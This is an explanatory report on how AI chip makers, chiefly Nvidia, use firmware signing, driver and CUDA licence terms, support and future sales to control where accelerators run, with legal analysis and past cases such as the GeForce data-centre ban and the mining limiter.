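# How chip makers' software, firmware and service terms can control where and how AI accelerators are run

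## What does an AI accelerator still need from its maker after it is sold?

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the parallel arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. Most accelerators in data centres are graphics processing units (GPUs), a kind of chip first developed for video games. Nvidia is the leading designer and AMD its best-known rival. Both companies design their chips and write the core software that makes them usable, but pay manufacturers such as Taiwan's TSMC to produce them. In debates over chip control, the "maker" is therefore the designer, not the factory. A customer who buys an accelerator owns the hardware but still depends on the maker for the software that runs it, fixes for faults in that software, repairs and the next order of chips.

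Governments care about this dependence because of export controls, rules that forbid companies to send listed products to certain countries or users without official permission. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of advanced accelerators. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the purpose as limiting military and surveillance uses by adversaries. Some chips are still diverted, meaning that they are moved to a place or user for which the exporter had no authorisation. US prosecutors have charged smuggling rings with trying to move more than $160 million worth of Nvidia processors into China, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports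 that authorities believe billions of dollars' worth got through, with Southeast Asia as an important transit point. Neither figure is a good measure of diversion, because the first comes from criminal charges and the second is a guess about a hidden trade.

Once a chip has left the exporting country, that country's customs officers can no longer control it. A company can also use chips in a foreign data centre without importing anything. The Commerce Department tried to close this gap with rules on remote access that took effect on 19 November 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The maker, however, may still deal with whoever runs the chip. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would make its location-checking software compulsory for neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out accelerators) outside the United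 States. It disclosed no penalty for refusing, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. How much pressure Nvidia can put on neoclouds to comply depends partly on what the chips need from Nvidia to keep working.

The word "licence" has three meanings in this field. A software licence is the contract under which a maker lets a customer use its drivers and programming libraries, and a customer who breaks it faces a contract claim. An export licence is a government's permission to ship a controlled product to a given destination or user, and a company that ships without a required one breaks the law. An operating licence would be a cryptographic permit without which the chip itself would stop or slow down. Operating licences are still a proposal for AI accelerators. O'Gara and colleagues discuss a version called "offline licensing",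 in which a chip would need a fresh licence after a set amount of work but could receive it without a network connection.

### From the silicon upwards

The silicon is the only layer that nobody can rewrite after the sale. It contains the arithmetic circuits and a small read-only memory that stores the first instructions the chip runs.

The next layer up is firmware, low-level code that runs on the chip or its board and starts and manages the hardware. Nvidia writes and signs the firmware for its chips. The maker computes a signature for each piece of firmware with a private key that it keeps to itself. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but producing one requires the private key. If somebody alters the code, the check fails.

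The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes how Hopper, the Nvidia generation that includes the H100, and its successor, Blackwell, start up. When the power comes on, a dedicated security processor starts from read-only memory, before the server has loaded its driver. The driver then sends this processor a message with the address of the next piece of firmware, a hash (a short fingerprint of the code), a public key and a signature. If the signature is valid, the security processor starts that firmware, which then verifies and loads the program that manages the rest of the chip. Ampere, the data-centre generation before Hopper, reaches the same point through more stages. Starting from unchangeable code is normal in the industry, according to the kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)*.

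This arrangement gives the maker a monopoly on firmware but no communication link to the chip. Every message in the documented start-up sequence passes between the chip and its host server, so no step depends on a reply from Nvidia. The firmware for the management processor comes in the same package as the driver and, according to Nvidia's *GSP Firmware*, is stored in a folder on the owner's disk.

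The driver is the program on the host computer through which the operating system uses the accelerator. Nvidia's driver has two parts. One runs inside the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, and Nvidia publishes its source code under open-source terms. For Blackwell and later chips, this open version is the only one. The other part runs in user space, alongside ordinary programs, and TechSpot points out that its source code stays closed. The two parts must have matching versions. AMD's open-source driver effort was already more than a decade old when Nvidia first published its kernel code in 2022, OSNews noted.

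An owner with good programmers can therefore rewrite the kernel part of the driver, but not the firmware beneath it. According to Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git*, even Nouveau, an open driver developed separately from Nvidia's, can load Nvidia's firmware files to run the chip. AMD, though open about its drivers, also delivers its firmware as prebuilt binary files.

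The programming libraries sit on top of the driver. Nvidia's platform is CUDA, which programmers use to write code for its chips and which gives AI software ready-made routines for heavy mathematics. The CUDA software that communicates with the driver is closed. CUDA is probably also the hardest layer to replace, because so much AI software depends on it and would need rewriting, or at least extensive testing, to run on anything else. Nvidia lets customers use its driver software only with chips it designed, and forbids them to decompile the closed portions.

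Large AI systems connect thousands of accelerators, using cluster management software to divide work among them and monitor their condition. The technology writer Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, sorts Nvidia's programs by task. DCGM reports the condition of individual servers, Base Command schedules jobs and organises data, and a fleet monitor collects readings from many sites in one place. The fleet monitor, which Nvidia (2026) now offers as Fleet Intelligence, cannot switch a chip off. Owners can find substitutes for much of this software. Red Hat, for instance, documents how to run AI models on Nvidia accelerators under its own platform without direct internet access.

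Warranty, spare parts and technical help are labour and goods rather than code, and customers often get them through a firm other than the chip maker. Nvidia's *Enterprise Solution Support* (2025) says that the company helps to diagnose a faulty GPU, but that the customer has to get the replacement through the firm that built the server. GIGABYTE, one such firm, gives a three-year warranty on its standard servers only if they are sold through authorised channels, according to its *Enterprise Products Warranty Information*, so a smuggled server may have no valid warranty from the start. Nvidia includes three years of support with DGX systems, the servers it sells under its own name. It sends engineers to swap parts and sells spares for customers to keep, but it ties each right to support to a particular company, which cannot pass it on. Independent technicians can do some of the same work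 if they can find parts.

### What stops when contact stops

An accelerator with working software keeps running without further contact from its maker, unless something in it is built to expire. Nvidia's customers run whole clusters this way. Nvidia's *Overview and prerequisites* for Mission Control, its software for operating AI data centres, recommends an "air-gapped" installation, one cut off from the internet, for most deployments. The owner downloads the software once and does everything afterwards inside the data centre. Nvidia gives similar instructions for managing GPUs with Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system for running programs across many servers. It wrote these instructions for legitimate customers, but they would work as well for anyone else who has the files.

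Some software for AI accelerators is built to expire. Nvidia's vGPU software, for example, divides one GPU among several virtual machines (simulated computers that share a real one). According to Nvidia, where software enforces the licensing, a virtual machine that fails to obtain a licence degrades over time. Twenty minutes after it starts, CUDA programs slow down and the frame rate drops to at most 15 per second. After 24 hours, CUDA stops working. These limits are in the vGPU driver rather than the chip, so they don't apply when the same GPU runs an ordinary data-centre driver.

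For most owners, losing the maker's support mainly means losing new software and fixes. Nvidia maintains its data-centre drivers in branches. According to its *Driver Lifecycle*, a production branch gets bug fixes and security updates for up to one year, and a long-term branch gets them for three. The long-term Linux branch released on 4 November 2026, number 620, will have security support until 4 November 2029, according to endoflife.date, a community-run tracker. Owners can move to newer branches only until those branches drop support for their chips. Nvidia once supported its Maxwell, Pascal and Volta generations in the same driver as their successors, but its current driver supports only Turing, the generation after them, and later chips. Even customers on good terms with Nvidia eventually lose service, typically five years after a product goes off sale, according to the company's *References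 and Guidelines*.

Owners can also get the maker's software without dealing with the maker. The Linux distribution Ubuntu supplies Nvidia's drivers through its own channels, under the policy in its *NVIDIA GPU Driver Updates*, and Nvidia permits such redistribution for open-source operating systems if nobody modifies the files. How a cut-off affects the owner therefore depends on whether third parties keep supplying new versions. The table assumes a server with a newly released long-term driver, and its entries are inferred from the published support periods, not observed in a real cut-off.

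| Time since the maker cut contact | What the owner has lost in any case | What the owner has also lost if no third party supplies software |
|---|---|---|
| First day | The maker's help desk, its repairs and parts, and new orders | The next releases of drivers, firmware and CUDA |
| One year | Any machine that has failed and that the owner's spares cannot mend | A year of security fixes, and the use of new AI software that requires a newer CUDA |
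| Three years | More machines, at a pace set by failures and the market in used parts | Every fix that the long-term branch received in its lifetime, and a growing share of new AI software |

At each of these dates, the machines that haven't failed can still do the work they did on the day of the break. That may be enough for an owner who wants to keep running the same programs. A company competing at the frontier of AI development would be held back much sooner by the missing software, and sooner still by the missing chips.

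### Four kinds of lever

A maker that wants to restrict its chips can write a promise into a contract, build in a technical lock, refuse service, or refuse to sell the customer more chips.

The contract is the quickest of these to take legal effect. Nvidia's driver licence ends automatically, without notice, if the customer breaks any term, including compliance with US export law. The customer must then immediately stop using the software and destroy all copies, even if they already have the chip. But ending the licence changes nothing in the chip itself. To enforce the duty, the maker has to find out who holds the chip and bring a claim somewhere that will enforce the outcome. This can take months or years, and may fail altogether against a holder abroad.

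A technical lock acts on the machine itself. If the maker built it in before the sale, it can take effect within minutes or hours, as the vGPU clock does, and the maker does not need to know who has the chip. A lock the maker devises after the sale has to come in new software, which the owner of an air-gapped cluster can decline to install. To stop only some chips of a model, the maker needs a way to tell them apart, such as a list of serial numbers, but it still does not need the holder's name.

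Refusing service affects an installed chip only when it develops a fault or its software becomes outdated. This may take months, and the timing depends partly on luck, since one cluster may lose a critical part in the first week while another runs for years. To refuse service, the maker has to recognise the chip or the customer. The maker can often do this when a customer requests a repair, because the customer has to come forward and say what is broken, but a holder who never asks for service remains unknown to the maker.

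A chip maker can put pressure on an owner who wants more chips by threatening to refuse future sales, though a refusal doesn't affect the chips already installed. A cloud company planning its next data centre may comply before the maker has refused any order. Nvidia already uses this leverage. Tom's Hardware reports that cloud providers in Southeast Asia must enrol in Fleet Intelligence to get official partner status, which brings preferred access to scarce chips. To use this leverage, the maker has to link the chips in question to a customer it can turn away. Buyers who order through shell companies, one of the diversion routes investigators have traced, can return under another name.

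## Can a software licence restrict where and how a chip is used?

A buyer owns an accelerator but not the driver that runs it. Nvidia's *Terms of Sale* (2025), which govern orders through its online marketplace, transfer ownership of the hardware when the buyer takes possession, but Nvidia or its suppliers still own the software and only give the buyer permission to use it. Installing a program means copying it, which under copyright law generally requires the copyright owner's consent. Nvidia can therefore consent to copying for some uses and places and refuse it for others. A chip whose owner can't lawfully run the driver is close to useless for AI, even though nobody else has claimed any right over the hardware.

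Nvidia has used this power most openly against its own gaming cards.

### The ban on gaming cards in data centres

GeForce is Nvidia's brand for gaming cards, and Titan was its brand for costlier cards built on similar chips. In late 2017 Nvidia added a sentence to the licence for GeForce and Titan drivers stating that the software was "not licensed for datacenter deployment", except for blockchain processing, the computing behind cryptocurrencies such as Ethereum. The change was purely contractual, so cards already in data centres kept working.

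Sources disagree about when Nvidia added the clause. Sakura Internet, a large Japanese hosting company, gave the date as 30 November 2017 in a customer notice that appears in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Forbids GeForce Driver Deployment in Data Centers* (2017). The Register's *Nvidia*, an early report, mentions a stored copy of the terms dated 31 December that did not yet contain the clause. Sakura's date is more credible because TechPowerUp quoted the clause on 26 December. Nvidia may have updated different web pages at different times.

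Hosting companies had a financial reason to want gaming cards, which were much cheaper than data-centre cards. According to The Register, a GeForce GTX 1080 Ti cost $699 and a Tesla V100, then Nvidia's latest data-centre card, more than $9,000. The V100 was about twenty times as fast at 64-bit arithmetic, which some scientific work needs but much AI and research work does not. One reader commenting on TechPowerUp's article, citing Sakura's own specifications, estimated that its Titan X servers offered about four times the value for money of its best Tesla option.

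Nvidia had earlier kept businesses away from GeForce cards by artificially limiting the cards' performance, according to bit-tech's *Nvidia clamps down on GeForce use in data centres*. By 2017 it could no longer do this without also slowing the cards for consumers. A contract could distinguish between the two groups even when they bought the same card.

Nvidia gave a different reason, telling The Register that GeForce and Titan cards were not designed for round-the-clock work in stacked racks, whereas Tesla cards came with a three-year warranty covering data-centre use. This may well be true, but it doesn't explain the exception for blockchain, since cryptocurrency miners also ran cards day and night in crowded rooms. Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia updates GeForce EULA to prohibit data center use* reports that many people suspected Nvidia of wanting data centres to pay for Tesla cards. The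 exception fits better with that motive, because miners were unlikely to pay Tesla prices and a ban on mining would probably have lost Nvidia sales.

Nvidia's agreement did not define "datacenter". When The Register asked, a spokesperson conceded that there were many types, and described them as typically larger installations, often with racks of servers, that give many users access to always-on GPUs. Morris (2018), in *Nvidia Bars Use of its Consumer Video Cards in Data Centers*, described the ban as covering large-scale commercial or research settings, but the clause does not use those words. In *NVIDIA GeForce Datacenter Ban*, a post on the forum of the hardware seller Lambda Labs, the writer guessed that a small rack in an office server room would be safe and a warehouse full of servers would not.

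Users of smaller systems had to guess whether Nvidia's ban on data-centre use applied to them. In *New NVIDIA EULA prohibits GTX/Titan cards in datacenters*, Phantom107 (2017) warned other users of the image-rendering program Octane that linking computers with these cards together made a data centre, and that Nvidia now forbade this. A member of the Octane team replied that the term meant only cloud providers, and cited a definition by the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body. But that definition covers any complex of servers, network equipment and storage that provides computing services, so a university's cluster could qualify.

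A technician at an academic medical research facility told The Register that the clause could expose researchers to legal threats for processing data on cheap cards. Nvidia replied that it did not intend to prohibit non-commercial or research uses below data-centre scale. That statement did not amend the agreement, which Nvidia could change only in a signed document.

Nvidia also told The Register that it would enforce the clause by discussing each unlicensed use with the user, and it advised anyone in doubt to contact its sales department.

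According to a machine translation published by TechPowerUp, Nvidia wrote to Sakura that downloading the GeForce driver onto its Titan X servers infringed copyright, and urged it to stop offering those servers. In response, Sakura announced on 21 December, three weeks after the change, that it was taking expert advice and had suspended new orders for the servers, although no court had ruled on Nvidia's claim. It continued to offer its Tesla models.

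Nobody appears to have sued anyone under the clause, and no user has publicly reported losing the right to a driver because of it. Some companies went on renting out gaming cards. In *GeForce Software Licence*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a start-up asked whether it could rent them out too, as it said LeaderGPU and iRender already did. The reply was that Nvidia did not allow GeForce cards in data centres, except for blockchain, and that customers who put them there violated the agreement. Cloudzy's *GPU VPS ホスティング* advertises two gaming cards, the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090, alongside data-centre models. Customers can therefore still rent gaming cards openly, years after the ban, though the advertisement doesn't prove a breach, because Cloudzy may have a separate deal with Nvidia.

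### What the driver terms forbid now

Under clause 2.8 of Nvidia's current driver agreement, dated February 2025, customers may use GeForce and Titan software only on cards they own, and not in a data centre. Nvidia has dropped the earlier exception for blockchain, and the agreement still does not define "data centre".

Clause 2.7 matters more for AI accelerators, because it isn't limited to gaming cards. Customers may not rent out the driver or "provide commercial hosting services" with it unless Nvidia expressly allows it. Nvidia does permit customers to use the driver themselves, on machines they own or lease. Taken literally, these terms mean that a neocloud that rents out H100s needs further permission from Nvidia for its entire business. Large cloud companies presumably have this permission in separate contracts. Nvidia could make the permission depend on location checks, for example,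 and would have grounds to object if a neocloud operated without permission. There is no public sign that Nvidia has used clause 2.7 in this way.

In clause 2.6, Nvidia forbids customers from bypassing technical limits, encryption or authentication in the software. The older GeForce agreement banned modification and reverse engineering but had no such clause. The clause now protects limits such as the timed slowdown in the vGPU driver. If Nvidia added a location check to a future driver, this clause would already forbid owners from disabling it.

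Nvidia can also impose new terms on chips it has already sold by attaching those terms to new software. This is how the 2017 ban came to cover cards that people had bought without any such restriction. The Lambda Labs post concluded that drivers released before 30 November 2017 were probably still safe to use in a data centre, while later ones came with the ban. An owner who dislikes a new term can therefore keep the old driver and do without later fixes. Buyers of newer cards don't have this choice, because old drivers don't support those cards.

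### CUDA terms on rival chips and whole countries

Nvidia uses its CUDA terms to make it harder for customers to move their programs to other makers' chips. Nvidia's tools compile CUDA programs to run on its own chips. A translation layer converts the compiled program to run on a rival's chip, without the original source code. ZLUDA, a project that Intel and AMD both took part in for a time, works this way.

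Clause 1.2 of Nvidia's *EULA* (2026) for CUDA, last revised in January 2026, forbids customers to decompile or otherwise take apart the output of Nvidia's tools in order to translate it for a non-Nvidia platform. The term has been in Nvidia's online agreement since 2021, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia bans using translation layers for CUDA software* (2024). The licence text installed with the software lacked the term in versions 11.4 and 11.5 but has included it since version 11.6. Tom's Hardware suspected that Nvidia was targeting ZLUDA and Chinese GPU makers such as Denglin and Moore Threads, but Nvidia had not commented.

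The term is narrower than the headline suggests. Developers may still recompile their own source code for another chip, and AMD and Intel supply tools to help them. Nvidia forbids reverse-engineering its tools' output, but running a translation layer that somebody else wrote may not count as that. Nvidia would also struggle to enforce the term against a company that built a translation layer without ever accepting the CUDA agreement. The same agreement accepts that developers own their applications, so Nvidia can't easily claim that translating an application copies its work, unless the application includes parts of Nvidia's libraries.

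This term does not restrict where an Nvidia chip runs. It affects control indirectly, because a customer who would find it expensive to leave Nvidia has more reason to accept other conditions Nvidia sets.

The CUDA agreement does restrict location in another way. By accepting it, customers confirm that they are not in a country under a US embargo. Nvidia may also end the agreement if it decides to stop providing CUDA in a country, even if customers there have done nothing wrong. They must then promptly stop using the software, destroy their copies and, if Nvidia asks, confirm this in writing. For an ordinary breach, a customer has thirty days after a warning to fix it. Nvidia could therefore withdraw the right to use CUDA from every user in a country at once, though installed copies would go on working.

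### Would a court enforce these terms?

Before enforcing a licence restriction, a court would have to find that the user had agreed to the licence. Users don't normally negotiate driver agreements, and under the older GeForce terms a person accepted by downloading or using the software. US courts generally enforce standard terms if the user had fair notice of them and did something that signalled agreement. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), a federal appeals court refused to enforce terms that users would have seen only if they had scrolled down past the download button. A company that clicks "agree" on Nvidia's website will struggle to deny that it agreed. A technician who installs the driver from a Linux distribution may have a better argument for not having agreed, although Nvidia requires distributors to pass on the agreement with the files.

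However, denying having accepted the agreement can hurt a user's case, because the agreement is both a contract and the user's permission to copy the software. A user who never accepted it needs another legal basis for running the driver.

Patents would not help Nvidia much, because a company's patent rights in a product end when it sells the product. The US Supreme Court applied this rule, called exhaustion, in *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017). Lexmark had sold toner cartridges at a discount to customers who promised not to reuse or resell them, and another company acquired the empty cartridges, refilled them and resold them. The court held that Lexmark could not sue for patent infringement, even over cartridges it had sold abroad. Lexmark could perhaps still sue its own customers for breaking their promise. By the same reasoning, Nvidia can't use its patents to control a GPU it has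 sold, whoever holds the GPU now. Nvidia avoids a similar result for its driver by licensing copies instead of selling them.

In the EU, supplying software under a licence can legally count as selling it. The EU's Court of Justice held in *UsedSoft v. Oracle* (2012) that a company has sold a copy of a program if it supplies the copy for a fee with permission to use it indefinitely, and that the customer may then resell that copy. Nvidia doesn't charge separately for its ordinary drivers, so it is unclear whether the ruling applies to them. Even if it does, the right to resell a driver doesn't include a right to use it in a data centre.

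Nvidia's remedies also depend on whether a user has broken a promise or infringed copyright. In the leading case, *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), Blizzard's terms banned programs that played its online game World of Warcraft automatically. The federal appeals court that covers California held that players who used such a program broke their contract but did not infringe Blizzard's copyright. To infringe, a user has to exceed the limits of the copyright owner's permission in a way that involves one of the owner's exclusive rights, such as copying. Blizzard still won part of the case under a separate law against circumventing technical protection. The ruling is especially relevant to Nvidia because its agreements, like Blizzard's, choose Delaware law, and its local federal courts in California have to follow that appeals court.

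Nvidia seems to have worded the data-centre clause with this distinction in mind. It withheld permission to deploy the software in data centres, rather than asking customers to promise to keep gaming cards out of them, and deploying software involves copying it. Nvidia's letter to Sakura relied on the same argument. The bans on circumvention and on translating CUDA programs look more like promises, so breaching either might give Nvidia only a contract claim.

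Nvidia could reply that any breach ends the driver agreement automatically, so every later copy is unauthorised. The judges in the Blizzard case warned that a result of this kind would let software companies turn any behaviour they disliked into copyright infringement. No court appears to have ruled on Nvidia's wording, and a judge could reasonably accept or reject the automatic termination argument.

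European rules on unfair terms mostly protect consumers. Under the EU's 1993 directive, a standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance at the consumer's expense. The directive therefore does not protect a company that runs a data centre. German courts also review standard terms between businesses, and might reject a ban that depends on an undefined word. But EU law generally lets businesses choose which country's law governs their contract, and Nvidia's choice of Delaware law could deprive a German company of that protection.

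EU copyright law is a more serious obstacle to the CUDA translation term. The 2009 Software Directive lets a lawful user decompile a program when this is indispensable to making an independently written program work with it, and a contract can't take this right away. The developer of a translation layer could rely on the directive, but a court would have to decide whether moving CUDA programs to a rival's chip is the kind of compatibility it protects.

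### A warehouse with 500 gaming cards

Suppose a company in California puts 500 GeForce cards in a warehouse, installs Nvidia's standard driver and rents the cards to AI developers by the hour.

The company breaks the data-centre clause. The licence doesn't define a data centre, but that is little help to the company, since a warehouse with racks of always-on GPUs for many users matches the description Nvidia gave The Register. The company also breaks the ban on commercial hosting, because Nvidia lets it share the driver only with its own employees and contractors and those of its subsidiaries, not with paying customers. It could try to avoid these problems by renting out bare machines and letting each customer install the driver, but those customers would then be in breach because they would be running GeForce software on cards they don't own. The company breaks the circumvention clause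 only if it also disables some protection in the software.

Nvidia could sue because it is the other party to the agreement and owns the copyright. Neither a competitor that had paid for data-centre cards nor the government could sue under the agreement. The rental firm being sued might point out that Nvidia has tolerated other rental firms for years, but under the agreement, failing to enforce a term doesn't waive it.

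The agreement sets out a slow procedure for most disputes. Nvidia and the company must first try to settle informally. If that fails, the dispute goes to an arbitrator, normally in Santa Clara County, where Nvidia has its headquarters, unless the company opted out in writing within its first thirty days. The arbitrator can decide who is liable and order the company to stop, but can't award damages, so Nvidia has to go to court afterwards to get money. To protect its intellectual property, Nvidia can ask a court in any jurisdiction for an injunction, which is quicker. This gives Nvidia a good reason to argue copyright infringement rather than breach of contract.

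An injunction would hurt the company most. It would still own 500 cards, but could run them only with software that didn't need Nvidia's permission. An independent driver such as Nouveau might keep them working, but the company would lose the closed CUDA software that most of its customers want.

Damages are harder to predict. At the 2017 prices, 500 Tesla V100s would have cost over $4 million more than 500 GTX 1080 Tis. A court would not simply award Nvidia the difference, because the buyer might have bought far fewer of the faster cards, or none. If Nvidia proved infringement and had registered its copyright in time, it could instead ask for statutory damages, which US law sets at $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Installing one driver on 500 cards would not multiply that amount, because the driver is still a single work. Nvidia would probably resolve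 a case like this with a letter and an offer to sell the buyer more expensive cards, which is how Sakura's case began.

### A company with diverted chips

Suppose a company in China runs 500 H100s in its own data centre. A distributor in Southeast Asia bought the chips legally, then resold them through two shell companies without the export licence that US law required. The Chinese company has never dealt with Nvidia.

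Most of the terms in the warehouse case don't apply here. The H100 is a data-centre product, and the company uses its chips for its own work. It also meets the condition that the driver run only on GPUs that Nvidia designed and sold "directly or indirectly", since Nvidia sold these chips to somebody. But it breaks the trade compliance term, which requires users to obey US rules on destinations, users and uses. The CUDA agreement contains a similar term. The distributor may have promised Nvidia not to resell the chips, but the Chinese company made no such promise.

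Whether the company agreed to the licence terms depends on how it got the software. If its engineers downloaded the driver from Nvidia's website, Nvidia can argue that they accepted the terms. If the servers arrived with everything installed, the company can deny that it agreed, and Nvidia would have to rely on copyright alone.

Nvidia could sue in California and might well win, especially if the company didn't turn up. But a company with no property in the United States can ignore the judgment. China has joined the 1958 New York Convention, under which courts enforce foreign arbitration decisions, but they may refuse if the parties never validly agreed to arbitrate or if enforcement would be contrary to public policy. A Chinese court could easily find that shutting down a Chinese company's AI computers to support American export controls violated that policy. Nvidia could sue for copyright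 infringement in China instead, but would face the same political difficulty.

Nvidia would also have trouble proving a loss. It received its price for the H100s, unlike in the warehouse case, where it could claim to have missed out on more expensive sales. The harm is to US export policy, and contract damages don't compensate Nvidia for that. Nvidia also couldn't recover the chips, because it had sold them. The best it could hope for is an order to delete the driver, which the company using it could reinstall from a backup.

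If Nvidia can't find out who has the chips, it can act only against the distributor. The distributor probably wants to buy more H100s, so it may cooperate without a court case.

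## Can firmware or drivers make a chip refuse a task?

A lock built into a chip or its software does not need a court to enforce it, so it could work as well on H100s diverted to China as on gaming cards in California. Chip makers have already sold products that slow down on one task, or that keep some functions switched off until the customer pays. They did this for commercial reasons, not to control AI, but their experience is the best available evidence of how long such locks last.

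### How a maker keeps control of the firmware

The maker's control begins with a permanent record in the chip of which public key to trust. The signature check alone would not keep anyone out, because the start-up message described in the Linux kernel documentation also includes the public key. Without the record, an attacker could sign altered firmware with their own key and send the matching public key. Makers usually store the record in read-only memory or in fuses, tiny links that the factory can burn out once and nobody can restore.

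Each H100 also has its own private key, which Nvidia burns into fuses during production, according to the security software company Edgeless Systems. When the chip starts, it computes a hash of its firmware, and it can then sign a report containing that hash. This process, called attestation, lets someone remotely check which chip they are dealing with and what firmware it runs. But attestation doesn't restrict the chip, and it only helps someone who can demand a report and act on it.

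The signature check stops altered firmware from starting. On one version of the H100, a separate security device checks the GPU's stored firmware before the GPU can start, according to an Nvidia product brief quoted in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024). A valid signature proves only that the code was signed by someone with Nvidia's private key, not that the code is free of mistakes. The check also covers only firmware, so a chip that has started correctly will run any program its owner gives it unless the firmware or driver contains some further restriction.

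Nvidia has used signed firmware to withhold functions since 2014. That September, in *NVIDIA Falcon Microprocessor Security*, Nvidia engineer Ritger (2014) told the developers of the independent driver Nouveau that some features of its new chips would work only with firmware signed by Nvidia. He expected the number of such features to grow slowly. One function Nouveau lost was control of the clock speed, without which a card can't run much faster than it does at startup. Nouveau's *Accelerated Open Source driver for NVIDIA GPUs* lists automatic speed control for Turing and later chips, and manual control for some models that predate the signing requirement. The chips released between 2014 and 2017 that require signed firmware have neither. This lock has held for about twelve years, but few people had much to gain from breaking it, since anyone who wanted full speed could install Nvidia's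 own driver.

On Turing and later chips, Nouveau can control the speed because it loads Nvidia's closed firmware for the management processor. In a talk at the Linux Plumbers Conference, the graphics developer Dave Airlie said that Nvidia had moved its "secrets" into this firmware when it opened its kernel driver in 2022, and that most of the proprietary functions now run there. Nvidia therefore gave up little control by opening the driver, since a restriction in the firmware applies whichever driver the owner uses.

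An owner might still escape a new restriction by loading an older version of the firmware, whose signature remains valid. Rollback protection prevents this. Petrie explains that the chip stores the lowest version number it will accept, and that number can only go up. Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* states, for example, that once customers with Hopper systems use Nvidia's security features with firmware version 1.8.0 or later, Nvidia does not support returning to version 1.7.1 or earlier. The notice doesn't make clear whether the hardware would block the older version or Nvidia would decline to help.

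Rollback protection doesn't fully protect against a maker's mistakes. As Petrie points out, if a maker signs and releases firmware with a security flaw, any chip whose ratchet is still below that version will accept it indefinitely. The maker can publish a repaired version with a higher number, but that protects only the chips that receive it.

The driver is the most convenient place for a chip maker to put a restriction, because the maker can release a new driver every few weeks. But driver restrictions are also the easiest for an owner to avoid, by keeping an old version or trying a different driver. To enforce a driver restriction, the maker needs firmware or silicon that works only with the restricted driver.

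### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia tried this combination in 2021, when graphics cards were scarce and miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying them in bulk. Miners earned Ethereum by computing hashes, and a card's hash rate is how fast it computes them. In *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021), Nvidia announced that drivers for a new gaming card, the RTX 3060, would detect attributes of the Ethereum mining algorithm and cut the hash rate by about half. Miners could instead buy a separate line of cards that didn't produce graphics. According to PC Gamer's *Nvidia pulls dev driver that bypasses mining limiter*, the protection depended on a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and the BIOS (the card's start-up firmware).

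The RTX 3060 went on sale on 25 February with the limit already in place, so owners had no older, unrestricted driver to go back to. Within a month, Nvidia accidentally left part of the limiter out of a driver it released for developers and people testing early versions of Windows. Two German technology sites found that the card mined at full speed with this driver. Nvidia said the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" and withdrew it.

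Nvidia withdrew the driver too late, as Smith (2021) explained in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*. The driver carried Nvidia's genuine signature, so the cards accepted it, and it had no expiry date, so anyone with a copy could use it indefinitely. The damage was limited because the driver worked only on Windows, while industrial miners preferred Linux, and because some of Nvidia's other checks for mining still worked. But Smith estimated that an unrestricted card could earn about $5 a day in profit, so an owner with 1,000 cards had thousands of dollars a day at stake.

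Nvidia repaired the limiter at the end of April, but only for new cards. Its release notes listed driver 466.27 as required for RTX 3060 products shipped from mid-May. *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle* (Smith, 2021) suggests that Nvidia probably burned out a fuse or two in the new chips so that they would reject older BIOS versions. The newer BIOS would require a newer driver, which contained the repaired limit. Nvidia didn't label the revised cards differently, so buyers couldn't tell from the box which version they were getting.

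Nvidia also put the limiter into newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards, this time labeling them "Lite Hash Rate", according to Windows Central's *NVIDIA halves hash rate of RTX 3080, 3070, 3060 Ti*. Outside programmers fully defeated the limiter after about a year, as PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* reported.

In September 2022, Ethereum switched to a system that doesn't need mining. A month later, Nvidia removed the limiter in driver 522.25 without mentioning it in the release notes, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022). The limiter therefore lasted, in weakened form, for most of the time Nvidia needed it. It is unclear whether it left more cards for gamers, because chips were in short supply anyway.

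### Licence servers and features that customers pay for

Nvidia's vGPU driver checks whether each virtual machine has a licence, but doesn't examine what the customer is computing. The virtual machine gets its licence over the network from a licence server when it starts and returns it when it shuts down.

The version for AI and other heavy computing is stricter than the graphics version, in which CUDA stops after 24 hours. According to Nvidia's *Licensing*, a virtual machine that never gets a permit runs at full speed for 20 minutes, then its computing performance drops to an idle level. A machine that has a permit but loses contact with the server runs at full speed for longer, seven days by default if Nvidia's cloud service issued the permit. Full performance returns as soon as the machine gets a valid permit. The seven days protect paying customers from a network fault or a broken server,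 but they also delay the effect of any deliberate cut-off.

Nvidia enforces some licenses only by contract. Its *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide* shows that software checks for a license when a customer runs professional 3D graphics on a whole GPU, but not when the customer runs ordinary PC applications on it. Where only the contract applies, Nvidia's diagnostic tool reports the product as licensed even if the customer has no license.

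Hobbyists have got around parts of the vGPU restrictions. Large customers have less reason to try, because they would save only the licence fee and would risk their support and future orders from Nvidia.

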